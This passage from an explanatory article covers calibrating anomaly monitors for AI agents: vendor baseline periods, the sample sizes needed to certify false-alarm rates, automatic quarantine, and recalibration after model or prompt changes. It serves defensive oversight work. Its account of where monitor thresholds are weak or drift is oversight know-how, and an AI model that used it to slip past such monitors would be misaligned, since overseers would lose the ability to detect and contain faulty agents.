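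### Learning periods measured in days

Vendors usually state how long to collect normal behavior, not how many independent examples to collect. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends two to four weeks of measurements for each agent, such as how often it uses each tool or hands a case to a person. The same period can mean very different amounts of evidence:

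| Sessions a day | Sessions in 14 days | Lowest rate certifiable with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 19% |
| 5 | 70 | 4.2% |
| 40 | 560 | 0.53% |
| 10,000 | 140,000 | 0.002% |

The last figure is too optimistic. Two weeks contain only two weekends, and perhaps no product launch or service failure, so the 140,000 sessions are weak evidence of how the threshold will perform in unusual weeks. One advantage of counting days instead of sessions is that the company has to sample more than one busy afternoon.

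CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, learns a range of expected values for a measurement and can raise an alarm when a value falls outside it. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the service trains on up to two weeks of data, but customers can switch on anomaly detection with less. Customers also choose a number that sets the width of the range. This number is not a target false alarm rate, so customers who want to know that rate have to measure it.

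AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends that severe anomalies automatically cut off an agent's access and quarantine it within minutes. It advises teams to establish the baseline "during normal operation" but doesn't specify how long to collect data or how many examples to use. If an agent handles 100 sessions a day and any alarm can quarantine it, a 1% false alarm rate would shut it down about once a day. Automatic quarantine therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a review queue does, and setting that threshold takes many more examples.

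Microsoft's security products vary more. Sentinel's machine-learning detections typically train for 7 to 21 days. One detection in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, looks for employees who appear to travel impossibly fast. It learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Ten examples could certify by rank alone only that the false alarm rate is at most 26%, but this detection also uses travel times and other users' locations. Another Entra detection stays off for at least five days while it learns a new user's sign-ins.

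Microsoft describes a baseline of each AI agent's normal activity but doesn't state how long it takes to learn. Customers can set policies that block agents the service marks as risky. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* tells customers to define normal behavior and adjust thresholds by testing them on real data. It doesn't mention that the final threshold needs a test on data that nobody used for tuning, because each adjustment makes the tuning data weaker evidence of how the threshold will perform.

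The security company Exabeam concedes in *Agent Behavior Analytics* that many agents exist for one operation and end before anyone can establish a baseline. For these agents, a deployer could calibrate on the type of agent instead, counting each agent as one example.

A large number of examples doesn't guarantee a known false alarm rate either. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a monitor on 5,752 normal agent runs, then chose the threshold that best balanced precision and detection on a validation set where half the runs were artificial anomalies. The reported results imply that the monitor flagged about 5% of normal test runs. But the best balance depends on the share of anomalies, which is far below half in most real traffic. The validation set included 1,015 normal runs, and Advani could have certified a 1% false alarm rate by keeping 299 of them out of all tuning, provided those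 runs were independent.

### When to recalibrate

Dubey concludes that the healthy runs used for calibration must come from the exact conditions in which the agent will work, including its tools, usual response times and temperature (the setting that controls how random a language model's output is). Matching one condition may not be enough. When Dubey raised the temperature and calibrated on runs at that temperature, the monitor still flagged 36% of healthy runs.

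A change to the help desk can affect the scores in several ways:

| Change | What may shift | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated language model | Wording and length of replies, and any activations the monitor uses | Fresh sessions with the new model, and possibly a new scoring rule |
| New instructions to the chatbot | Style of replies and which requests it refuses | Fresh sessions with the new instructions |
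| New tool | The steps the chatbot takes and the data it receives | Fresh sessions, including enough that use the tool |
| New group of customers | Topics and languages | Sessions from that group, and possibly a separate threshold |

The company can get an early warning by sending stored customer messages to the new version of the chatbot and checking whether the scores change. This works best for single questions, because in a longer conversation customers would have reacted differently to the new replies. For longer conversations, the company needs another limited release, in which 40 randomly chosen customers a day use the new version while everyone else stays on the old one.

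AWS recommends updating baselines weekly for agents that are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually make every day look unusual. But a schedule alone can miss a sudden change. AWS notes that CloudWatch can take up to several hours to adapt after such a change and may raise false alarms in the meantime. A company that knows when it will release a new version can put the monitor into silent mode beforehand and rely on fixed rules until the monitor has a new threshold.

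Frequent changes to the chatbot also limit the rate a help desk can certify. If it rewrites the chatbot's instructions every Monday and collects 40 sessions a day, it will have at most 280 sessions from each version, fewer than the 299 required. It could certify a 5% rate with 59 sessions by Tuesday evening, give the new version to more customers at once, or change the instructions less often.
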